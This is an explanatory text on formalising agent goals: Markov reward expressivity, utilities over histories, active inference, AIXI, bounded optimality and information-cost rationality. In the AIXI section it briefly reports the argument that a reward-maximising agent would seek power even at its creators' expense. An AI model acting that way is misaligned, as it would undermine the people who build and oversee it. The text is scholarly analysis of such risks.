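The discount factor $\gamma$ is part of the goal, because changing it can change which policy the same rewards favour. Suppose a cleaning robot can earn 1 per step where it is, or spend three steps earning nothing on the way to a dirtier room where it will earn 2 per step. Staying is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total discounted reward. Moving is better when $\gamma = 0.9$ (14.6, against 10 for staying) but worse when $\gamma = 0.5$ (0.5, against 2).

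A reward function of this kind is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest step. This makes planning much cheaper. The best achievable return from each state satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big],$$

so an algorithm can find the best action state by state, without comparing whole histories. There is also always a best policy that is stationary, which means that it chooses by the current state alone and ignores how the agent got there. Many of the limits of rewards come from this fact.

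A POMDP adds a set of observations and the probabilities $p(o \mid s)$ with which each state produces them. The rewards still depend on the state, but the agent can't see it, so its best policy generally depends on the history. The history matters only through the agent's belief $q_t$, so the agent can plan as if the belief were the state, with expected reward $\sum_s q_t(s) R(s,a)$. The player in the coin game used its belief in this way to decide when to switch to guessing two heads.

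Individual reward values mean little by themselves. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to words and take their meaning to be the ranking of policies they produce. Small changes to the rewards can change this ranking. If a marathon runner adds a reward for beating the previous day's time, the best policy may be to run slowly every other day. An equal penalty for running slower than the day before would remove the advantage of doing this.

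### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal that the agent receives over time. This became known as the reward hypothesis. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), it matters to AI researchers because it implies that solving reinforcement learning, the problem of learning to collect as much reward as possible, would be enough to build AI. This implication assumes McCarthy's view that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals.

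Whether a reward function can express a goal depends on what counts as expressing it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward function to rank all policies correctly. They point out that requiring only that the desired policy be optimal is trivial to satisfy for any deterministic stationary policy, since one can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. The ranking of the other policies also matters because training often fails to find the best one. For example, in a small grid with an exit and a fire, the instruction to reach the exit as fast as possible leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

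### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Markov reward functions cannot always express even a much coarser ranking, one that only divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that in some environments, for some of these divisions, no Markov reward function scores every acceptable policy higher than every unacceptable one.

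Their example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies take each action in exactly one state. Imagine a robot that walks back and forth between two rooms and switches the light on or off at each visit. Its owner wants exactly one room lit. The policies "on, off" and "off, on" are acceptable, while "on, on" and "off, off" are not. The robot visits the rooms in the same order whatever it does, so the score of a policy is a contribution $c_1$ from its action in the first room plus a contribution $c_2$ from its action in the second. It follows that

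$$J(\text{on, off}) + J(\text{off, on}) = c_1(\text{on}) + c_2(\text{off}) + c_1(\text{off}) + c_2(\text{on}) = J(\text{on, on}) + J(\text{off, off}).$$

If both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor or how the agent moves between the states doesn't help.

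Instructions like this are not especially unusual. "Always move in the same direction" fails for the same reason, because it makes the right action in one place depend on the action taken elsewhere. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. It works because a policy's score is a sum of the rewards, weighted by how often and how soon the policy visits each state, so the requirements are linear inequalities. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward function, and such sets were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

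The robot's owner can express the task by including in the state whether the other room is lit and rewarding the robot for setting the opposite. So the result limits what rewards can express under a given description of the state, and someone has to choose that description.

### The condition on time

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories rather than policies, partly because an agent whose goal is a list of acceptable policies has little left to work out. They assume the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms for lotteries over finite histories, which gives a utility $u(h)$ for each history. If rewards may depend on the whole history, the reward hypothesis then follows directly, because each step can be rewarded by the amount it adds to the utility, and these rewards sum to $u(h)$. But calculating them requires a complete memory of the past.

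To get a Markov reward they need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $x$ be a single step (an observation and an action), and let $x \cdot A$ be the lottery in which $x$ comes first and $A$ follows. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires each step $x$ to have a factor $\gamma(x)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all $A$ and $B$,

$$u(x \cdot A) - u(x \cdot B) = \gamma(x)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

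Bowling and colleagues write the same condition without utilities, as indifference between two lotteries. Going through $x$ first may weaken the agent's preference between two futures, by a factor that depends only on $x$, but it can't reverse the preference. Suppose $x$ is a week of rain and $\gamma(x) = 1$. The agent then has no preference between these coin tosses:

- rain followed by a week at the sea, or else a week at home
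- rain followed by a week at home, or else a week at the sea

The rain is equally likely in both, and the agent doesn't mind which of the other weeks it delays.

Rearranging the equation shows that $u(x \cdot A) - \gamma(x)\,u(A)$ is the same for every future $A$. We can call this quantity $r(x)$, which gives

$$u(x \cdot A) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\, u(A).$$

Applying this step after step gives a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms, and there is a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean. The preferences also determine the discount factor, which may differ from step to step. A constant factor below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a constant factor of 1 gives an undiscounted total. For tasks with no end, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from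 some time onwards, the agent always likes the histories produced by the first policy at least as much as those produced by the second.

The robot's owner violates the fifth axiom. The owner wants the second room dark if the robot has lit the first, and lit if the robot has left the first dark, and no factor $\gamma(x)$ can reverse a preference in this way.

The theorem does not settle whether all goals satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues set aside the evidence that people choose inconsistently, arguing that a goal differs from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That argument covers inconsistent choices made by mistake, but some people may hold goals that violate the axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues observe that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject incomparable and incommensurable values. The person who could not compare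 the Fabergé egg with the wedding album has no reward function unless we first fill in the missing preferences.

### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate examine which of three kinds of goal that engineers often have can be expressed by a Markov reward. One kind combines several objectives, such as profit and safety. They prove that if any single reward function ranks policies the same way as the combined goal, then so does a weighted sum of the objectives' separate rewards. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot give one objective strict priority, maximise whichever objective is doing worst, or maximise one objective subject to a limit on another.

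Bowling and colleagues show that such limits can violate independence. Suppose a delivery company wants to maximize profit while averaging at most one accident a year. Plan A brings \$10 million and one accident, plan B brings \$20 million and two accidents, and closing down brings neither. The company prefers A to B, because B breaks the limit. But if a coin toss will decide whether the company closes down or carries out its plan, B averages \$10 million and one accident, while A averages \$5 million and half an accident, so the company prefers B.

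Markov rewards also cannot express some attitudes to risk. An agent might reasonably prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Expected utility theory can easily represent this preference with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the return grows, such as its logarithm. Skalse and Abate proved that no reward function can represent such a utility. If two reward functions order all conceivable courses of events alike, and $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, then their returns differ only in scale and by a constant. The logarithm of a return orders everything as the return does but differs from it in more than scale and a constant, so no reward function has that logarithm as its return. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent has already collected, and a Markov reward does not depend on that amount.

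The proof covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that cannot occur in the given environment. In an environment that branches like a tree, so that each state has only one possible past, a designer can construct rewards that express caution. But the designer needs to know the environment in detail, and the rewards would not work in another one. Adding the running total to the state is more practical. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work in which Ávila Pires and colleagues use this method for goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

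The third kind of goal concerns what the agent could do, as in "you should always be able to return to the start". An agent can satisfy this without ever going back. In any one environment, a designer could penalise the states from which the agent cannot return. But Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward function works for such a task in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what the agent could do. This matters for a robot that learns in a simulation and then works in the real world, where the states with no way back may be different. Special-purpose algorithms exist for some tasks of all three kinds, so the difficulty is often in writing the goal as a reward rather than in learning to pursue it.

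### Utilities over whole histories

Without the restriction to single steps, the utility can be any function of the complete history. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) include this option in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, which compares 17 ways to specify an objective. Such a utility can handle the robot's lights and the cautious gambler. It cannot handle the delivery company, because an expected utility always satisfies independence. It also cannot handle the instruction to keep a way back open, because a history contains only what happened.

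Subramani and colleagues found no formalism that was both highly expressive and easy to optimise, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. A reward machine is one compromise. It adds a small memory with a fixed number of states and lets the reward depend on it. The robot needs only one bit to remember whether it left the last room lit.

Unrestricted utilities can also leave an agent with no best policy. Suppose the utility of first pressing a button at step $n$ is $1 - 1/n$, and the utility of never pressing it is 0. Pressing one step later is always better, but waiting forever gives 0. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) avoid this by requiring continuity, which means that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. They proved that a best policy then exists, even for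 a very general agent that makes no Markov assumption. Discounted sums of bounded rewards meet this condition because rewards in the distant future count for almost nothing.

Wyeth and Hutter also had to consider histories that break off, as when an agent is destroyed. With rewards, the agent collects nothing more after the history ends. In one of their examples, the agent can take 1 at each step, or try for 2 with an even chance that the history ends before it gets the reward. If the steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always taking 1 is worth 1 in total, and always trying for 2 is worth 2/3 on average. But if all the rewards were negative, the agent would do best to end the history quickly. With a utility over histories, the designer can choose directly how bad an ending is.

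A plan's value can sometimes be calculated step by step even when the agent's preferences depend on history. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for this. One of them requires the agent to agree with its future self once the next state is known. The value of a plan then follows from the values of its continuations, although the agent's attitudes to time and risk may depend on everything that has happened so far.

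This greater freedom makes it less informative to learn that an agent maximises a utility over histories. For any deterministic policy, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history whose actions all agree with the policy and 0 to all others. The policy then maximises expected utility. Dennett similarly chose a lectern's beliefs and desires to fit what it would do anyway.

A Markov reward lets us generalise from one occasion to the next. If turning left is the single best action at some junction, an agent that maximises the reward will turn left there every time, however it arrived. Complete histories never repeat, so an arbitrary utility over histories is compatible with turning left on the first hundred visits and right on the next. To predict anything, we have to assume more about the utility, for instance that it depends on only a few features of the history. A model with more memory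 can describe more goals, but we need more observations to identify which goal an agent has.

### Goals as preferred observations

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated with Karl Friston, describes perception and action in the same terms. Its basic quantity is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that an agent gave to what it observed. The theory also uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

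$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, r) = \sum_z q(z) \log \frac{q(z)}{r(z)},$$

which measures how badly a distribution $r$ approximates $q$ and is zero only when they are equal.

Exact Bayesian updating is often too expensive, so the agent chooses its belief $q$ from a family of simpler distributions. As Levine sets it out, the agent picks the belief with the lowest variational free energy,

$$F(q, o_t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \bar q_t(\cdot \mid o_t)\big) - \log \bar q_t(o_t),$$

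where $\bar q_t$ contains its predictions just before the observation. The last term is the surprise, which the choice of $q$ does not affect. Lowering the free energy therefore brings the belief closer to the one that Bayes's rule would give.

To act, the agent also needs a goal, which is a distribution $g$ over the observations it would like to receive. It looks for a policy with a low expected free energy,

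$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi[-\log g(o_t)] \;-\; \sum_t I_\pi(z_t; o_t).$$

The expectation is how surprising the agent expects the observation $o_t$ to be, measured by its goal rather than its predictions. The mutual information $I_\pi(z_t; o_t)$ is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state $z_t$ from the observation.

Levine's example is a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C. Suppose $g$ assigns 98% to 37°C and 1% each to 35°C and 39°C. With natural logarithms, the surprise is 0.02 at 37°C and 4.6 at the other two temperatures. If going out without a coat leads to 35°C half the time and 37°C otherwise, the expected surprise is 2.3. If a coat reduces the chance of 35°C to 5%, the expected surprise is 0.25, so the creature puts on its coat. The creature may have predicted the cold accurately, so this isn't surprise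 in the ordinary sense.

Leaving out the information term, this is ordinary maximisation of expected utility, with

$$u(\tau) = \sum_t \log g(o_t).$$

Conversely, any bounded utility $v(o)$ over a finite set of observations becomes a distribution if we make $g(o)$ proportional to $e^{v(o)}$. For example, a utility of 2 for tea and 0 for coffee becomes a probability of 88% for tea and 12% for coffee. The resulting utility is a sum over single observations, so it has the same limits as a Markov reward and could not express the wish to have exactly one room lit. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general version with preferences over whole courses of events.

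The information term can change the agent's choices. Suppose a sign will reveal which of two equally likely paths leads to a warm cave. Reading it provides $\log 2$, or about 0.69, nats of information. An agent that maximises expected utility reads the sign only if this might improve a later choice. The active-inference agent counts the 0.69 in favour of reading it even when it has already decided to go home. Levine describes this as a substitute for planning that takes less computation, because the agent values information immediately instead of working out what it could do with it. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes give up utility to learn facts it can't use. The scale of the utilities also matters. Doubling them changes nothing in expected utility theory, but here it raises the probability of tea from 88% to 98% and gives the goal more weight relative to curiosity.

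A little algebra gives the expected free energy another form. The mutual information equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus their average entropy once the state is known, so each step contributes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(Q_\pi(o_t) \,\|\, g\big) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[H(o_t \mid z_t)\big],$$

where $Q_\pi$ is the agent's prediction under the policy and $H$ is entropy. Da Costa and colleagues call the corresponding terms in their version risk and ambiguity, and measure risk over hidden states instead of observations. They compare avoiding ambiguity to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, where one can at least see clearly. Risk is lowest when the predicted distribution matches the preferred one. If the agent can randomise and always sees what it gets, its best policy is to drink tea 88% of the time, whereas an agent maximising $\log g$ alone would never order coffee.

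The best-known objection to this approach is the dark-room problem. If living things minimise surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. This would follow if the agent judged surprise by its own predictions, since the room is perfectly predictable. Levine reports two standard replies. The first is that the agent judges surprise by its goal distribution, so a creature that prefers to observe a full stomach will find the room increasingly surprising. The second is that the information term favours observations the agent can learn from, and the room offers none. Random flickering on a screen would not attract the agent either, because the flickering carries no information about anything else.

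These replies answer the objection, but much of their explanation depends on $g$. The creature leaves the room because somebody has included food among its preferred observations or because it values information, not because of surprise as such. A theorist who writes down rewards could say much the same. Da Costa and colleagues derive their version from assumptions about physics, including that a sufficiently detailed description of the environment determines what the agent observes and does. They conclude that any reinforcement-learning agent meeting their assumptions behaves like an active-inference agent with some set of predictions and preferences. The framework is therefore very general, but, like unrestricted utilities over histories, it predicts little about a particular animal or program until someone specifies those predictions and preferences.

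## Ideal agents and agents with limited computing power

In both expected utility theory and active inference, somebody has to give the agent its world-model. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter removed this requirement by defining AIXI, an agent that assumes only that some computer program could generate its environment. A single equation determines AIXI's actions, but no computer can run AIXI. Other researchers have asked instead what it means to choose well with limited time, memory or information.

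### The AIXI equation

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, observes that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because nobody has defined the driving problem precisely enough to compute a solution. AIXI is a proposal for such a definition. At each step $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$ and then receives a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_k$. If its lifetime is $m$ steps, AIXI's action at step $t$ is

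$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \big[r_t + \dots + r_m\big] \sum_{p\,:\;U(p,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,e_1 \dots e_m} 2^{-|p|}.$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and $p$ is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment. The last sum includes only the programs that, given the agent's actions, print everything the agent has seen so far, followed by the future percepts $e_t \dots e_m$.

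Each program has the weight $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. This is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In an example from *Universal Intelligence*, someone lays twenty \$10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?". The player gets the note after each "yes" and loses it after each "no". After twelve rounds, the programs "yes always pays" and "yes pays, except that in round 13 the questioner shoots the player" both fit the evidence. If the second program is ten bits longer, it has 1/1,024 of the weight of the first. If these were the only programs left, AIXI would say "yes" again. Legg and Hutter consider this the intelligent answer even if the questioner does have a gun and a player who failed to notice the pattern might survive by luck.

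The alternating maxima and sums describe how AIXI plans. It starts from the last step of its life, finds the best action for every history that could lead there, and works backwards to the present. At each step, it takes the maximum over its own actions and a weighted sum over the environment's possible responses. An MDP planner works backwards in the same way, but over states. AIXI needs no Markov assumption because it plans over complete histories.

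This calculation also determines how much AIXI explores. It will try an unfamiliar action if what it might learn could bring enough extra reward later. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough, and that it never gives up reward for novelty alone. The active-inference agent, by contrast, will give up utility to learn facts it can't use.

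AIXI is optimal in the sense that it has the highest expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. It does not collect the most reward in every environment, as the example of the player with the gunman shows.

AIXI's goal is to maximise the reward it receives from outside. Wyeth and Hutter note that this goal would arguably lead it to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give. This is one reason they replace the rewards with a utility over histories. The histories that break off, which complicated their definition, come from programs that print some percepts and then nothing more. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. One can treat the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies, or as ignorance about what comes next.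 Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

### A measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter built a measure of intelligence from the same ingredients. They define the universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

$E$ is the set of computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length of the shortest program that describes it.

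IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very low score because it plays only chess, which is a fairly complex environment and so has little weight. A program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. But it fails if the reward comes from doing the opposite of what it did last time, a pattern that a program with a slightly longer memory can learn. Some environments require foresight. Legg and Hutter imagine a playground slide where resting at the bottom brings a small reward at once, and climbing brings nothing until the agent slides down. Climbing and then sliding brings more than five times as much reward as resting for two steps, but an agent that considers only its next reward will never climb.

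The rewards are part of the environment, so a high score means an agent can pursue many different goals. It does not indicate which goal the agent would pursue if nobody supplied a reward.

The weights are open to dispute. To support Occam's razor, Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence testers expect people to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their attempt to relate intelligence to decision making in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. The example shows what testers regard as a good answer, but not that simpler environments are more probable or that an agent's performance in them matters more.

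### Why nobody can run AIXI

Computing AIXI's next action requires knowing which programs will ever print the required percepts, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. AIXI is therefore uncomputable. Since it considers only computable environments, it cannot represent itself as part of the world.

Hutter therefore defined a computable version called AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per decision. He proved that it is at least as intelligent, by a formal ordering, as any agent within the same limits. However, its computation time is of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. There are already about $10^{30}$ programs of 100 bits, and programs that short can't do much.

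Practical approximations give up most of this generality. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes one called MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the sum over all programs with an efficient prediction method and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. The intelligence measure is similarly hard to turn into a practical test because it can be computed only in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

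Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a very large model to predict text may approximate AIXI's predictor, and that the approximation improves with scale. An agent would also need explicit search and planning. They describe the arguments for this as incomplete and inconclusive.

### The choice of universal machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. For many purposes this hardly matters, because any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other. Switching machines therefore changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of the interpreter. It also changes the number of mistakes made by Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI uses, by at most a constant.

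Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no such guarantee holds for AIXI. They start with any computable policy $\pi$, however poor, and construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of environments, $\xi$, for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, it receives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. They then choose a small number $\varepsilon$ and give AIXI the prior

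$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This still gives some weight to every computable environment. While AIXI follows $\pi$, the two parts predict the same percepts, so no observation can shift its belief from one to the other. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI remains 99% sure that departing from $\pi$ leads to hell. If the highest possible value is 1, any other action is then worth less than 0.01, and AIXI will follow $\pi$ as long as it expects more than that from $\pi$. For example, $\pi$ might predict only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly. AIXI would then be right a third of the time, though it could be right half the time by tossing a coin.

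Another of their constructions is a machine that scrambles the agent's actions. Suppose AIXI has two possible actions and lives for $m$ steps. Every program on this machine must begin with a key of $m$ bits, and the machine swaps the two actions at each step where the key has a 1. All keys have equal weight, so every sequence of actions has the same prospects and every policy is optimal.

Intelligence scores depend on the machine too. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses another. With a suitable choice of machine, a policy of doing nothing can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Researchers had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This property is trivial because every policy has it. For any policy,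 there are environments that reward exactly what it does and punish anything else.

These machines are contrived, but it is hard to write a rule that excludes them. One possible rule is that the machine and some standard machine must each be able to run the other's programs with a short interpreter. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, however, the machine built around the threat of hell needs only about seven extra bits to run programs written for the original. Somebody would also have to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to define a natural machine mathematically in 2010, but did not succeed.

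Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. AIXI has to start collecting rewards before it knows much, so it relies on its prior. If the prior discourages exploration, AIXI may never find out that the prior was wrong. Adding exploration helps on any machine. An agent called BayesExp eventually does as well as the best policy from its current situation, averaged over time. However, it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be disastrous, and it can meet this standard by falling into a trap that no policy could escape.

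*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent, while acknowledging that a bad prior can keep it from ever learning to act optimally. An ideal agent's behaviour depends on its initial beliefs as well as its goals, which limits what one can predict from the fact that it is ideal. Any deterministic policy maximises some utility over histories. Fixing the rewards does not avoid this triviality, because Leike and Hutter prove that for an agent with a finite lifetime, every policy is the one that AIXI would follow under some universal prior.

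### Good enough options and the best program

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that real decision makers satisfice, which means that they set an aspiration level and accept the first option that reaches it instead of looking for the best one. Suppose someone is selling a house, offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between \$200,000 and \$300,000, and waiting for each offer costs \$2,000. The best aspiration level is \$280,000, because the average gain from one more offer then equals the cost of waiting for it. The seller will need five offers on average and can expect to sell for \$290,000, less \$10,000 in waiting costs.

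But calculating the best level is harder than choosing the largest of several offers, because the seller has to know how the offers are distributed and what waiting costs. If this calculation also takes time, the seller has to decide how long to spend on it, which is another decision that takes time, and so on without end.

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* compares several definitions of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is impossible if computing that action takes time. A "calculatively" rational agent eventually finds the action that would have been best when it started thinking. For example, a calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. The statistician I. J. Good suggested that the utility should account for the resources used in deliberation,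 so that the agent finds the best combination of thinking and acting. But finding this combination is often harder than the original decision.

Russell and Subramanian's solution is to optimise the program instead of the action. Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of programs that a machine $M$ can run, and let $V(l, M, E)$ be the utility that results when $M$ runs program $l$ in environment $E$. A program is bounded-optimal if it is

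$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E).$$

For example, a chess program with one second per move might miss a winning sacrifice that it would have found in an hour. It could still be bounded-optimal if every program that finds this sacrifice within a second loses more games overall. Because $\mathcal{L}_M$ is finite, some program can always meet this standard, which is not true of perfect rationality. The regress also stops, because the agent only has to run $l^*$. The designer still has to find it, but can spend months searching before the first game.

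Limits on computing power can change behaviour in ways that are not simply mistakes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. When the game is repeated a known number of times, perfectly rational players defect in every round, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, therefore none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman proved a theorem, cited by Russell and Subramanian, that players with limited memory can reach an equilibrium in which they cooperate almost throughout. In the simplest case, the players don't have enough memory to count the rounds, so they can't wait until the last one to defect.

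Bounded optimality is relative to a machine and an environment, so even a slightly faster processor may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker version that ignores constant factors in speed, as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms. They can construct programs that meet this weaker standard whatever the time pressure. They also accept that the best program may be neither elegant nor illuminating, so a theorist may know that a system is bounded-optimal and still understand little about how it works.

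### Charging the agent for information

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun represent limited resources as a cost within the decision itself. The agent starts with a default policy $p_0$, which is how it would choose without thinking. Any other policy $p$ has a cost that depends on how far it departs from the default. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, assume that the agent maximises

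$$\mathbb{E}_p[U] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0).$$

The first term is expected utility, and the second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the default, multiplied by a price $1/\beta$. The best policy is

$$p(x) = \frac{p_0(x)\, e^{\beta U(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} p_0(x')\, e^{\beta U(x')},$$

and the objective then has the value $\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z$.

Suppose there are two options with utilities 1 and 0, the default is to pick either with probability 1/2, and $\beta = 2$. The agent picks the better option with probability $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 0.88, which is also its expected utility. The divergence is about 0.33, and the objective subtracts half of that from the expected utility, giving about 0.72. If the agent always picked the better option, its expected utility would be 1, but half the divergence would be about 0.35, so the objective would be about 0.65.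 If it kept to the default, the divergence would be zero and the objective would be 0.5.

$\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the agent follows its default, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always picking the best option. For negative $\beta$ it favours bad options. Other researchers fit $\beta$ to observed choices to score how well a goal explains those choices.

Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. The cost depends only on the probability of the part that remains. It adds up over successive steps, so that going from eight routes to four and then to one costs the same as going from eight to one directly. And reaching a less probable part costs more. Probabilities multiply over successive steps while the costs add, so the cost $f$ must satisfy $f(pq) = f(p) + f(q)$. The only functions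 that do this and meet the other conditions are

$$f(p) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \log p, \qquad \beta > 0.$$

Each halving of the possibilities therefore uses up $(\log 2)/\beta$ units of utility. The assumptions don't determine $\beta$, because it is only the exchange rate between information and utility. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) compares this to compressing a gas. Pushing a single molecule into a fraction $p$ of its box takes work proportional to $-\log p$, and the temperature sets the constant of proportionality.

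An agent that had to solve this optimisation problem explicitly would face the same regress again. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent draws options at random, keeps the best so far, and stops when its resources run out, without reasoning about its limits. An observer can then describe its choices by a probability distribution and interpret $\beta$ as the number of draws. In the example with two options, the best of three draws is the better option with probability $1 - (1/2)^3$, or 0.875, which is close to the 0.88 for $\beta = 2$. Ortega and Braun prove that the two descriptions converge as the number of draws grows. But with many draws, the agent picks the best option almost every time under either description, so the theorem gives the least information about agents with small resources.

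The model can also explain some choices that violate expected utility theory. If the agent applies the same formula to chance events with a negative $\beta$, it acts as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are, which would explain why people avoid betting on Ellsberg's urn when they don't know the odds. The choices people make between Allais's lotteries are harder to explain. Ortega and Braun suggest that $\beta$ might change with the context, but the model explains much less if $\beta$ can change from one question to the next.

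The choice of default also needs justification. Suppose a commuter likes driving and taking a red bus equally, and chooses each half the time. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour, an even default over the three options predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time. A default of one half for the car and one quarter for each bus keeps the prediction for driving at one half, but to choose it the modeller must already recognise that the buses are equivalent.

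The cost measures how far the agent's choice probabilities move from the default, not how hard it is to work out what they should be. If the agent has two chess moves to choose from and the default gives each probability 1/2, the cost of choosing the better move with certainty is $(\log 2)/\beta$, whether that move is obvious or takes a year to find. Ortega and Braun leave for future work the question of how their costs relate to the time and memory that algorithms use.

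### An agent that forgets

In Ortega and Braun's model, the agent chooses at random because choosing consistently takes a lot of computation. In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein used the problem of the absent-minded driver to show that choosing at random can also be the best policy for an agent that can be consistent without extra computation but lacks memory.

A driver is on a motorway with two exits that look the same. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. At an exit, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one. The best plan would be to pass the first exit and take the second, but the driver can't carry it out because they can't tell which exit they are at. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1.

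If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the expected value is

$$(1-p)\cdot 0 + p(1-p)\cdot 4 + p^2 \cdot 1 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The expected payoff is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. A single coin toss before the trip would not help, since it could only choose between always exiting and always continuing. The driver has to randomise separately at each exit to have a chance of continuing at the first and leaving at the second.

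The driver has no reason to abandon the plan on the road, because leaving and continuing have the same expected payoff. A driver who follows the plan always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so on seeing an exit, the driver should think it is the first with probability 3/5. Leaving is worth $\frac25 \cdot 4 = 1.6$. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit, assuming that the driver follows the plan at the second, and 1 at the second, so its expected payoff is $\frac35 \cdot 2 + \frac25 \cdot 1 = 1.6$.

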